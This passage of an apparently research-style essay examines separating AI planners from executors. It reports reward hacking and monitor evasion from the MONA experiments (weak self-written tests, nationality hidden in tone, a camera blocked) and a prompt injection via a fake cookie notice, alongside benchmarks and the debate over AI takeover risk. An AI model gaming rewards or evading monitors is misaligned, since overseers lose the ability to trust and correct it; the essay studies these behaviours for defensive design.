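| None | 53 | 52 | 60 | 10 |
| Tool Filter | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 7 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| DRIFT | 30 | 37 | 33 | 12 |

Tool Filter is the closest of these to a short list of repair actions. It selects the tools that seem relevant to the request before the agent starts, and blocks the rest. It failed because it often blocked tools that only became necessary later. Progent and DRIFT did better because they can adjust their restrictions during execution. The three stronger models still lost at least 15 points with either one. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

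CaMeL scored zero on tasks that Li and colleagues chose because a plan fixed in advance would not suit them. They count only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo, which Peters-Gill and colleagues used to make MultiAgentDojo. So few tasks can't account for most of the losses on MultiAgentDojo, which ranged from about 7 to 40 points. Even when an agent could in principle foresee every step, weaker models often failed to write a working program without seeing the data. Li and colleagues also told their agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because many would otherwise have stopped to ask. Agents therefore got no credit for handing a problem back, as a role-separated executor would do with a failure outside its list.

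Leaving the content of actions open recovers some of the loss. *ROPE* (2026) presents another defence and sorts the AgentDyn requests by what the user leaves undecided. When the request left only a parameter open, such as an amount to pay, agents with this defence completed 44.2% of the tasks, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT, the best comparable defence with a low rate of successful attacks. When the request left the action itself open, every defence did badly. Those eight tasks were also hard in their own right, and all four models tested failed three of them. If the gain with open parameters carries over to executors, a designer could repair more failures without lengthening the list of actions, but could no longer inspect every outcome in advance.

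### Writing the repairs into the plan

A planner can also anticipate failures and include the repairs in the plan it submits for approval. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything might appear. Their planner, which never sees the screen, writes a complete program that repeatedly inspects it, checks an assumption such as "a cookie notice is visible", and takes one of several prepared branches. A typical program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its parts were fallbacks that didn't run in a given run of the task.

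The fallbacks made a large difference. On 60 tasks that a small model, UI-TARS, had solved without restrictions, an earlier version of the planner with no guidance on checks and fallbacks solved 11 within three attempts. With the guidance, it solved 35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks without restrictions. When it followed fixed plans, it solved 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five, though the second figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed plans because it includes only tasks that the unrestricted agent had already solved, and that agent might have failed some of them on a second try.

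People can read such a plan before approving it, but how much work this takes depends on the plan's structure. If 40 yes-or-no branches are nested one inside another, there are only 41 routes through the program. If they come one after another, there can be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Many of the steps are also clicks, and approving a click doesn't settle where it will lead. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed an approved branch for closing cookie notices and ended up on a site of the attacker's choice.

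The executor could also consult the planner without showing it anything untrusted. Foerster and colleagues tested this with Fides, a system in which the planner chooses one action at a time and does not see what the tools return. Fides solved 33% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks on the first attempt and 67% within five, compared with 42% and 65% for plans written in advance. However, it used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as an unrestricted agent, while the fixed plans used 1.88 times as many. Most of the extra tokens came from sending the planner the whole history at every step, so an executor that consulted it only after a failure outside its list would probably use far fewer.

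## Restricting how far ahead the executor looks

A designer can restrict the executor's lookahead (the number of future steps it considers when choosing an action) instead of its list of actions. In the strongest version of this reply, the executor looks only for a way back to the approved plan within two or three steps, and if it finds none, it stops and reports the failure. It doesn't need long-range strategy because the approved plan already covers everything after the detour.

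PLANEX's kernels define "back to the plan" exactly, since each kernel lists what must be true for the plan to succeed from a given step on. When a robot is at the lab door and the badge reader is dead, its state matches no kernel. By taking corridor B and then using the keypad, it can reach a state in two steps where it holds the vial and the door ahead is open. Those two conditions are the kernel of step four. A robot that looks only two steps ahead can therefore find this repair without considering anything beyond the door.

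Even with a short lookahead, a single action can do harm. The fire alarm opens the lab door in one step, so a robot with a lookahead of one would find that repair and miss the one that uses corridor B. The designer would still have to remove the alarm from the permitted actions. A lookahead limit is meant instead to stop the robot from combining steps that each look harmless into a harmful plan.

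### The cost of looking further

Suppose an executor can perform 50 different actions. It then has 50³ = 125,000 possible sequences of three steps and 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, of ten. A program that checks a million sequences a second would take an eighth of a second to check all the three-step sequences and about 3,100 years to check all the ten-step ones. Even a crude program can therefore find repairs of a few steps quickly in this case, but de Haan and colleagues proved that limiting the number of added steps doesn't make repair tractable in general.

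The work of searching longer sequences does not stop a good planner from looking far ahead, because many sequences lead to the same state. In the version of the vial world with 36 possible states, a program that remembers which states it has examined never has to examine more than 36, however long the sequences get. The designer therefore has to limit how far ahead the executor looks.

Lookahead is easy to restrict in a conventional planner because it is a number in the code, but a trained network contains no such number. The Sokoban networks produced one move at a time, yet they computed whole routes internally. Instructing a language model to think only about the next step may change what it writes without changing how far ahead it computes.

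### What one-step choices reveal

A theorem by Richens and colleagues seems to support the lookahead reply. Their main result was that an agent competent at goals with many sub-goals must encode a world model, but their Theorem 2 concerns an agent that cares only about immediate outcomes. Every goal it receives has the form "be in one of these states right after your next action", and it always chooses an action with the best chance of success. According to the theorem, an examiner who knows this agent's whole policy still can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any transition probability.

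The proof uses a world in which all the actions available in a state have the same chances of leading to each next state. Every choice is then equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Those shared chances could have any values, so the agent's choices don't show what they are. For example, if someone asks the robot at the lab door to have the door open after its next action, it presents its badge. The badge reader may work nine times out of ten, or only one time in a hundred, with every other action just as unlikely to open the door.

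One-step goals reveal so little because they only require the robot to compare one action with another. The either-or goals behind Theorem 1 make it bet on whether the reader will work, and such a bet takes at least two actions. So Theorem 2 does not extend to an executor that looks two or three steps ahead. An executor that only looks for a way back to one plan never has to make such bets, however far ahead it looks, because its task is so narrow.

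The theorem also shows only that a short-sighted agent does not *need* a world model, and such an agent may still have one. The agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had explicit models. An examiner who gave them only one-step goals could not have worked out any of the probabilities from their choices, but the agents would still have had the models. Similarly, a capable language model used as an executor and told to look one step ahead keeps everything it learned about buildings, locks and people in its earlier training.

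### When looking less far works better

Short lookahead sometimes improves repairs, which makes it easier to defend. It can help because an executor's prediction errors accumulate over a sequence. If the executor predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a three-step sequence right 73% of the time and a ten-step sequence right 35% of the time.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a more precise explanation for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are problems with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the planner looks, so that a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, which is 2 steps for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The planner may use a smaller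 γ than the one people use to judge its results.

They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which always takes the largest immediate reward. The count never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1 it includes a large share of all policies. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can then be optimal. A planner that looks far ahead therefore has many more policies to choose from, and a fluke in its data can lead it to a bad one. Statisticians call this overfitting, as when a curve has so many adjustable parameters that it fits the noise.

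Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward that the planner loses by its choice of policy. If γ₀ is the discount factor used to judge the results, then with probability at least 1 − η,

loss ≤ *R*(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2*R* / (1 − γ)²) × √( log(2*SA*Π/η) / (2*n*) ).

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and *n* is how often the planner has observed each action in each state. The left-hand term bounds the loss from short-sightedness and vanishes when γ = γ₀. The loss from an inaccurate model is bounded by the right-hand term, which shrinks as observations accumulate. Its factor 2/(1 − γ)² rises from 8 at γ = 0.5 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is too loose to predict actual losses, but it explains why an intermediate lookahead is often best.

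Their experiments support this. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, had planners learn each problem from 5 to 50 ten-step random walks, and evaluated the resulting plans at γ₀ = 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, a lookahead of roughly two or three steps. The best γ rose with the amount of data. In another test, on the RockSample benchmark, the planner had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures at each move. An intermediate depth again gave the most reward, and the best depth increased when the planner could take 100,000 samples instead of 5,000.

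An executor repairing a plan is in much the same position, because it has left the states the planner prepared for. It may know corridor A well but corridor C hardly at all. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a suitable method, in which an agent learns how its prediction errors accumulate around each state and looks less far ahead where those errors are large.

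This finding complicates the safety argument for short lookahead, though, because the advantage shrinks as the executor learns more about the building. A designer who cares only about successful repairs will therefore keep extending the limit as the executor becomes more capable. Once the executor has an accurate model, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computation, and the plans may be worse. How much worse depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions, which Jiang, Singh and Tewari set out to measure in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

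### Dead ends

Some repairs succeed within the lookahead but make the goal unreachable. Suppose the robot can fix the badge reader by pressing a reset button, which requires an empty gripper. It puts the vial on the floor and presses the button. The reader now works, and all the preconditions of the next approved step are true, so the robot opens the door with its badge. But it has to be holding the vial to put it in the fridge, and its only action for picking up the vial requires the vial to be on the bench, so no sequence of its actions can now reach the goal.

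The robot made this mistake because it checked only the preconditions of the next step. The kernel for that step also includes "robot holds vial", so a robot that had to match the whole kernel would have rejected the repair. If the planner supplies the kernels and describes the building correctly, no completed repair can end in a trap of this kind.

The robot can still get trapped on the way to a kernel. When no kernel is within its lookahead, it can stop and report the failure, but a designer might instead let it take the most promising step and look again. Suppose it picks the step that brings it closest to the fridge. A stairwell next to the lab door has a landing just behind the wall where the fridge stands. The stairwell doors on every floor lock behind anyone who enters. The robot goes in, gets within two metres of the fridge, and can then only walk up and down the stairs. Looking three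 steps ahead would not have revealed the trap, because there is always another flight of stairs to take.

One more step of lookahead can make an agent do worse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training short-sighted agents, describes a small problem with one choice between two paths. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path and earns 91 points. An agent that looks two steps ahead sees enough of the other path to prefer it, but not the loss at its end, and finishes with −91. Only an agent that looks ahead to the end of the problem is certain to do at least as well as the others.

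### Long-range knowledge in a short search

The usual way to keep a short-sighted agent out of dead ends is to give it an estimate of how good each state is, learned from experience or computed by a long search. The agent then looks one step ahead and chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of everything that can follow the next state *s*′, and E stands for the average over chance. Farquhar and colleagues include a short proof, based on a standard result about such problems, that if *V* is exact for the best possible policy, this one-step rule is optimal over the whole problem. An executor with a lookahead of one and a perfect estimate therefore acts as well as a planner with unlimited lookahead.

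For the robot, the estimate might be the number of steps still needed to get the vial into the fridge. States with the vial on the floor or the robot in the stairwell would have no finite estimate, so the robot would avoid both traps. But suppose that the keypad is broken too, and that the search used to compute the estimate found a ten-step scheme that begins with waiting near the security desk until the guard leaves and then taking the master key. The estimates for the states along this scheme would be 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0. The robot would follow the whole scheme one step at a time without comparing two sequences.

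So a limit on lookahead achieves little unless the designer also controls where the estimate comes from. One safer source is the approved plan. The executor could score each state by how well the plan would turn out from there, which is a numerical version of matching kernels. For this case, Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if *V* is the value of continuing with some existing policy, good or bad, the one-step agent does at least as well as that policy from every state. Such an executor can improve on the approved plan a little at a time, but it cannot tell that a master key would be useful.

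### Many short repairs in a row

Limiting the length of each repair does not limit the total length of all repairs. A robot that may add three steps after each failure and meets ten failures can take up to 30 steps that nobody approved. If it has to end each repair at a kernel, it keeps returning to the approved plan. But if it may simply take the most promising step and look again, nothing brings it back to the plan, and its course can be as long as the plan or longer.

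The lookahead limit weakens Nebel and Koehler's construction, which builds a complete plan out of small repairs. In the vial problem, achieving the single condition "vial in fridge" took four new steps, so a repairer with a lookahead of three would find no repair. Whoever runs the loop could get round this by asking first for the vial in the gripper, then for the robot at the lab door, and so on. But choosing those intermediate goals is planning, and whoever runs the loop would be doing it, not the executor.

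An executor can also follow a harmful course of action that it never planned. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent looking a few steps ahead may complete a longer scheme if the first steps look good for other reasons. They consider this much less dangerous than a scheme the agent has searched for, because few long courses of action look good at every stage and still turn out badly. That is plausible for a robot in a corridor, but they offer it as a judgement, without proof. A designer who doesn't want to depend on that judgement can limit the total number of repair steps per plan and make the executor hand the problem back when it reaches the limit.

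### Training on immediate outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues apply short lookahead to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward of an episode, so it can learn early actions that earn reward only much later. Some of these are reward hacks, which earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own.

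Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent still learns to take actions that help later, as long as the overseer can see why they would. The researchers prove that this training gives the agent an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. The agent may still learn to mislead the overseer about the present action.

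They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each episode had two steps:

- **Writing code.** The agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests but not for thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
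- **Judging loans.** The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never noticed. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
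- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, a simple agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent first pushed a box in front of the camera and then collected the reward for both boxes. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended.

The box world experiments also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. When the approval was noisy, one-step agents often failed at the task, but even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without hacking at some intermediate horizon.

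For an executor, the most useful result concerns how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to send them to the copy. An overseer should therefore approve a repair because it makes sense, not because similar repairs have tended to get vials into fridges.

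An agent trained with MONA will not learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't appreciate, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so it would not stop a robot from setting off the fire alarm if the overseer failed to object. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still detect and correct, but recommended it for much more capable ones.

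MONA does not limit how far ahead an agent can look once it is in use. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained on single steps can still behave coherently over many, just as language models trained to predict the next word can write whole paragraphs. In the coding experiment, agents tried multi-step hacks during training with both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, but those trained with MONA received no reward for continuing. An executor trained this way may be able to plan as well as any other, though its training has encouraged different plans.

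Real overseers will also be less reliable than the ones in the box world, which had exact knowledge of good behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, replaced this perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and hacking behaviour. The table compares the best of these runs with the figures Farquhar and colleagues released for neural network agents.

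| Training | Intended behaviour (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 91.5 |
| MONA, perfect approval | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 11.9 | 0.0 |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed at its task most of the time. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to too little training. The agent had barely learned to push a box, so it had little opportunity to learn to block a camera, and the fact that it never hacked is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

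## Planning and repair measured in language-model agents

Researchers can test the argument against role separation in existing systems. If repairing arbitrary failures takes a planner's abilities, no executor should repair well but plan badly from scratch. A model that did so on the same kind of problem would be a counterexample, provided that its repairs took more than a retry. A model that plans well but repairs badly would be consistent with the argument, because repair may require other abilities besides planning, such as noticing that something has gone wrong.

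### Following a supplied plan

An executor has work to do even when the plan needs no repair. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured that work separately from planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge, so the model didn't have to devise either.

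All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

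steps, which is 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999.

In practice, the errors were not independent, because one mistake made the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and found that the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. An executor of this kind adds to its errors instead of repairing them. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

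Written reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six.

A model gets no credit in these scores for correcting its own mistakes, so they do not measure repair. But they suggest one reason executors are often capable planners. Designers who want a language model to follow long plans reliably will choose one that reasons before it acts, and such models also tend to be better planners. This applies only to steps that need a language model, because an ordinary program can do steps such as adding numbers without error.

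### Planning and replanning in one domain

The benchmark *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) comes close to the comparison needed for the argument. It contains eight kinds of task set in the same formally described worlds, such as stacking blocks. In one, the model makes a plan from scratch. In another, it has to recognise when all or part of an old plan will achieve a new goal, and in a third it replans after an unexpected change. Valmeekam and colleagues count only making a plan and finding an optimal plan as actual planning problems, and call the other six tasks simpler. Nebel and Koehler's theorems show that repair is not simpler in general, though it may be on small problems like PlanBench's, whose block-stacking tasks involve at most five blocks.

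For several years, language models were too weak at planning for a comparison between planning and repair to mean much. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that models working alone produced executable plans about 3% of the time. When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) still described progress on PlanBench as surprisingly slow.

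Scores have risen sharply since then. On four sets of PlanBench problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success rates of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, 77% for GPT-5 mini and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, without help from other software.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They checked every plan with a program. They also posed each problem with all its names replaced by random strings, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. The table gives the number of problems solved, with a leading classical planner for comparison.

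| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Language models have not mastered every kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) is a benchmark of problems about topological space. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average planning score of the models tested, at 49.8%. On the easy problems it scored 81.9%, and people scored 99.9%.

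The results of Corrêa and colleagues are relevant to replanning, although they did not test it. After a plan fails, what remains is an ordinary planning problem, so a model that can solve such problems from scratch can also repair the plan if someone correctly describes the new state to it. But a working agent usually has to work out that state itself.

### Recovery from broken tools

Most recent experiments on repair involve agents that use software tools, some of which the researchers break on purpose. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. The models did each task without faults and again with each of four kinds of fault. The faulty tool returned either an error message or false data, and the fault either disappeared after the first call or was permanent.

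An agent recovers from a temporary fault by trying again, and from a permanent one by finding another route or, if there is none, stopping. The recovery rate is the share of faults it encounters that it handles correctly, whether or not it finishes the task. The table compares the success rate without faults to the recovery rate for permanent error messages, both in percent.

| Model | Tasks completed without faults | Recovery from permanent errors |
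|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 27.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 22.9 |

The two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.72, but with clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly twice as many tasks as Qwen3.5-397B but recovered from a slightly smaller share of permanent errors.

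Zhu and colleagues conclude that replanning is a distinct ability. As further evidence, they fitted a trend to the six models with published weights, in which a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. However, this trend mixes models from different developers. The two Qwen3.5 models scored almost the same on success without faults (42.0% and 41.5%) and on recovery averaged over all four kinds of fault (29.6% and 29.5%), although the larger has 11 times as many parameters. The fitted trend may therefore reflect how each developer trains its models more than their size.

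A more serious obstacle to using these results to compare planning with repair is that agents that completed the tasks mostly followed plans they were given. Zhu and colleagues built each task as a chain of tool calls, then had a language model write a user's request that mentioned every step in order. The scores without faults are therefore closer to measures of execution than of planning.

Agents recovered less often when the repair involved more planning, as one would expect from the argument. When they could get around a permanent error with a simple substitution, such as one tool for another, the nine models recovered 57% of the time on average. They recovered only 23% of the time when they had to replace a series of tools with a different series, although those tasks were also slightly longer.

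When no other route existed and agents should have stopped, they did so only 12% of the time on average. This matters for role separation, which often relies on the executor to hand back problems it can't solve. Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests with a prompt that warned of faulty tools and told the agent to stop and report any step it couldn't complete. GPT-5.5 then stopped correctly 86% of the time when no other route existed, up from 19%. But it found a replacement series of tools only 5% of the time, down from 11%, so it may have become too ready to give up, though in a role-separated system that is a safer mistake than failing to stop.

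Agents often failed before they chose a repair. Even with the warning, they recovered from only 28% of the temporary faults that produced false data, such as negative stock counts and weather reports for the wrong city, compared with 81% of those that produced an error message. An agent notices a wrong weather report only if it has some idea of what the right one would look like, whereas a robot can hardly miss a door that stays shut. An agent can therefore plan very well and still recover poorly from faults of this kind.

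### When a retry is enough, and when it does harm

Without the warning, Qwen3.5-397B recovered from 78% of the temporary errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 60%, even though Qwen3.5-397B was much weaker at the tasks themselves. These repairs consisted of calling the same tool again, which takes no planning, so Qwen3.5-397B's higher recovery rate is not a counterexample to the argument.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several software frameworks that handle failures for an agent, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. A high recovery score may then be due to the framework rather than the model.

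Retrying can also make things worse. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied failures in which an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. For example, a payment goes through but the agent sees only an error. They ran each task with and without the fault under otherwise identical conditions, to measure recovery on tasks the agent was able to do. Their main study used two small Llama models and 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault, and in 46.7% of those cases they also succeeded in the matching run with the fault. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

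Much of this gap had little to do with the models' abilities. In one version of the study, software repeated any failed call up to three times, and 53% of runs ended with an action carried out twice. In another, each request carried a key that let a server recognise a repeat, and the same models recovered every time on the three tasks whose servers used the key.

The agent has difficulty here because it doesn't know what state it is in. Nebel and Koehler's repair problem starts from a known state, so even a perfect repairer in their sense could charge a customer twice if it was wrong about whether the first payment went through. It would first need to check the account.

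### Giving the roles to separate models

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, used separate models as planner and executor, both based on LLaMA-3.3-70B. The planner writes steps such as "go to the Contributors section" and the executor turns them into clicks and typing. They tested the pair on 165 tasks on websites, including an online shop and a code-sharing site, and compared an executor trained for this work with one without that training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

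| Planning | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Fixed plan | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Plan revised after every step | 44.2 | 53.9 |

The untrained executor completed only a tenth of the tasks on its own, but with revised plans it did about as well as the trained executor did with a fixed plan. An executor that is bad at working out what to do can therefore be useful if a planner makes the repairs, as STRIPS did for PLANEX. The experiment does not show whether either executor could have made those repairs itself.

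Some of the gain also came from things other than repair. Erdogan and colleagues gave the planner extra training in revising plans, and revisions often fill in details that nobody could have known at the start. For instance, a plan to follow a project's top contributor can't include a name until the executor has opened the list of contributors.

The planner revised the plan after every action, which Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge is slow. They suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes such a design. The executor checks whether the assumptions behind its current step hold and, if one seems false, gives the planner its evidence and asks it to reconsider. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), a third model, the supervisor, assesses the executor's progress and gives the planner a reason to replan. Neither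 design needs an executor that can repair plans, because checking an assumption is much easier than working around a false one.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a smaller base model. When both systems wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter system completed 53.3% of the tasks and the 70-billion-parameter system completed 57.6%, a difference of seven tasks. The comparison was between whole systems, so it does not show how a small executor would do with a large planner.

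### An experiment that would compare them directly

No published study appears to have compared planning and repair in current models on matched problems. Even if one found a strong correlation between the two, the result would be hard to interpret. Most agents use one general model for everything, and in *Plan-and-Act* the planner and executor began as copies of the same model. Such a model may be good at both tasks because its developers trained it on a large amount of varied data, not because one ability requires the other.

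A better experiment would use formally described problems like those of Corrêa and colleagues, so that a program could check every answer. The researchers would break a working plan partway through and give the model the resulting state, the goal, the possible actions and the old plan. In a matched planning problem, they would give it the same state, goal and actions, but not the old plan or any mention of a failure. The same action sequences would solve both versions, so any difference in performance would come from how the model used the old plan. Retrying would never help, and some failures would have no repair. The shortest repair would range from one step to the length of a complete plan.

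To deal with the problem of general models, the researchers would train small models that start with almost no planning ability. Some would practise repairs and others planning, with just enough examples of the other task to learn its format. A model that learned to make long, unfamiliar repairs but still failed at the matched planning problems would be strong evidence against the argument. If planning improved along with repair in the models trained on repairs, the argument would have much better support, and designers would learn how long an executor's repairs can get before it becomes a useful planner.

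The researchers could also test these models with Nebel and Koehler's construction. A model that had learned only three-step repairs should get stuck at the first goal condition that takes four steps. If it produced a complete plan anyway, it would have learned to plan from its training on short repairs.

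## What separating the roles protects when both sides are equally able

Suppose the robot that carries the vial runs on the same model as the planner. It could have written the whole plan itself, so step 5 of the argument, that the executor has a planner's abilities, is true of this robot without any theorem. The next two claims are that role separation was safe because the executor lacked those abilities (step 6), and that the separation therefore adds little safety (step 7). Whether these claims hold depends on what each safeguard in a role-separated system relies on.

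### Soares's dilemma

The best-known objection to dividing up AI systems was made before Drexler's open agency essay and concerns an earlier version of his idea. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a single rational agent, and described it instead as a broad collection of AI services. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised this idea in July 2022, in one of a series of imagined dialogues with other researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of their proposals.

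The imaginary Drexler suggests splitting AI into separate services that each help with part of a hard problem and have no goals of their own for the future. Soares replies that if the services fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful, they are irrelevant. If they do capture it, he argues, one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, which is getting a capable system to aim at what people want.

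The argument about executors applies this dilemma to one service. The restricted agents that completed almost none of the AgentDyn tasks illustrate its first half, and a general repairer illustrates the second.

Soares also expects undivided systems to gain abilities quickly and cause a disaster before people using the services can prevent it. If he is right, role separation can't protect the world from other people's AI, but it could still make the robot in the research building safer.

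Critics of the open agency model similarly argue that a system able to write plans that could defeat a superintelligent opponent would need an accurate model of the world in every domain and a way to search for plans that achieve a given goal. They say such a system is already close in design to a general agent. If they are right, keeping the executor simple would leave much of the danger in place.

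Defenders of the model reply that a system can produce plans without wanting anything. A language model trained to predict text can describe how a thief would steal the master key without wanting the key. This reply is less convincing for a model that its developers then train to complete long tasks, because that training rewards it for reaching goals.

### Replies that accept an able component

David Dalrymple (davidad) answered Soares's objection in a discussion of his proposal, the open agency architecture. In this design, people and AI systems first build a formal model that people can understand of the relevant part of the world, and specify what must not happen in it. A powerful optimiser then searches for a way to carry out a task within the model, and software checks the result against the specification.

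Davidad accepted that one component, the optimiser, would have enough general intelligence to be dangerous, but said the specification and the check would keep it directed at the right objective. He also accepted that his design avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could defer forever. He meant the design as a temporary measure until someone solves that larger problem. Another participant thought the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains understanding people lack and uses it for some impressive task without killing them. Davidad replied that the science in his system would mostly be known already, and that the new ingenuity would go into engineering, where the check applies.

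This reply covers a repair only if the formal model includes the failure. The optimiser can submit a policy that includes a response to a dead badge reader, and the software can check every branch of it. But if the plan fails on the waxed floor of corridor A, which the model does not include, the software could check a repair against the same model and approve a route on which the robot slips again.

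Drexler, who relies less on formal proof, writes that the open agency model describes roles and relationships, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he applies this to superintelligent systems and expects more capable ones to perform better in every role, including oversight. He agrees that a system that persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he thinks whether a capable system has such goals depends on how people design it and what tasks they give it.

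Step 6 therefore misdescribes the best-known argument for separating the roles, which never assumed a weak executor. Soares and Drexler disagree mainly about whether a very able component will develop dangerous aims, and theorems about the difficulty of repair do not help settle that question.

### Ability, authority and aims

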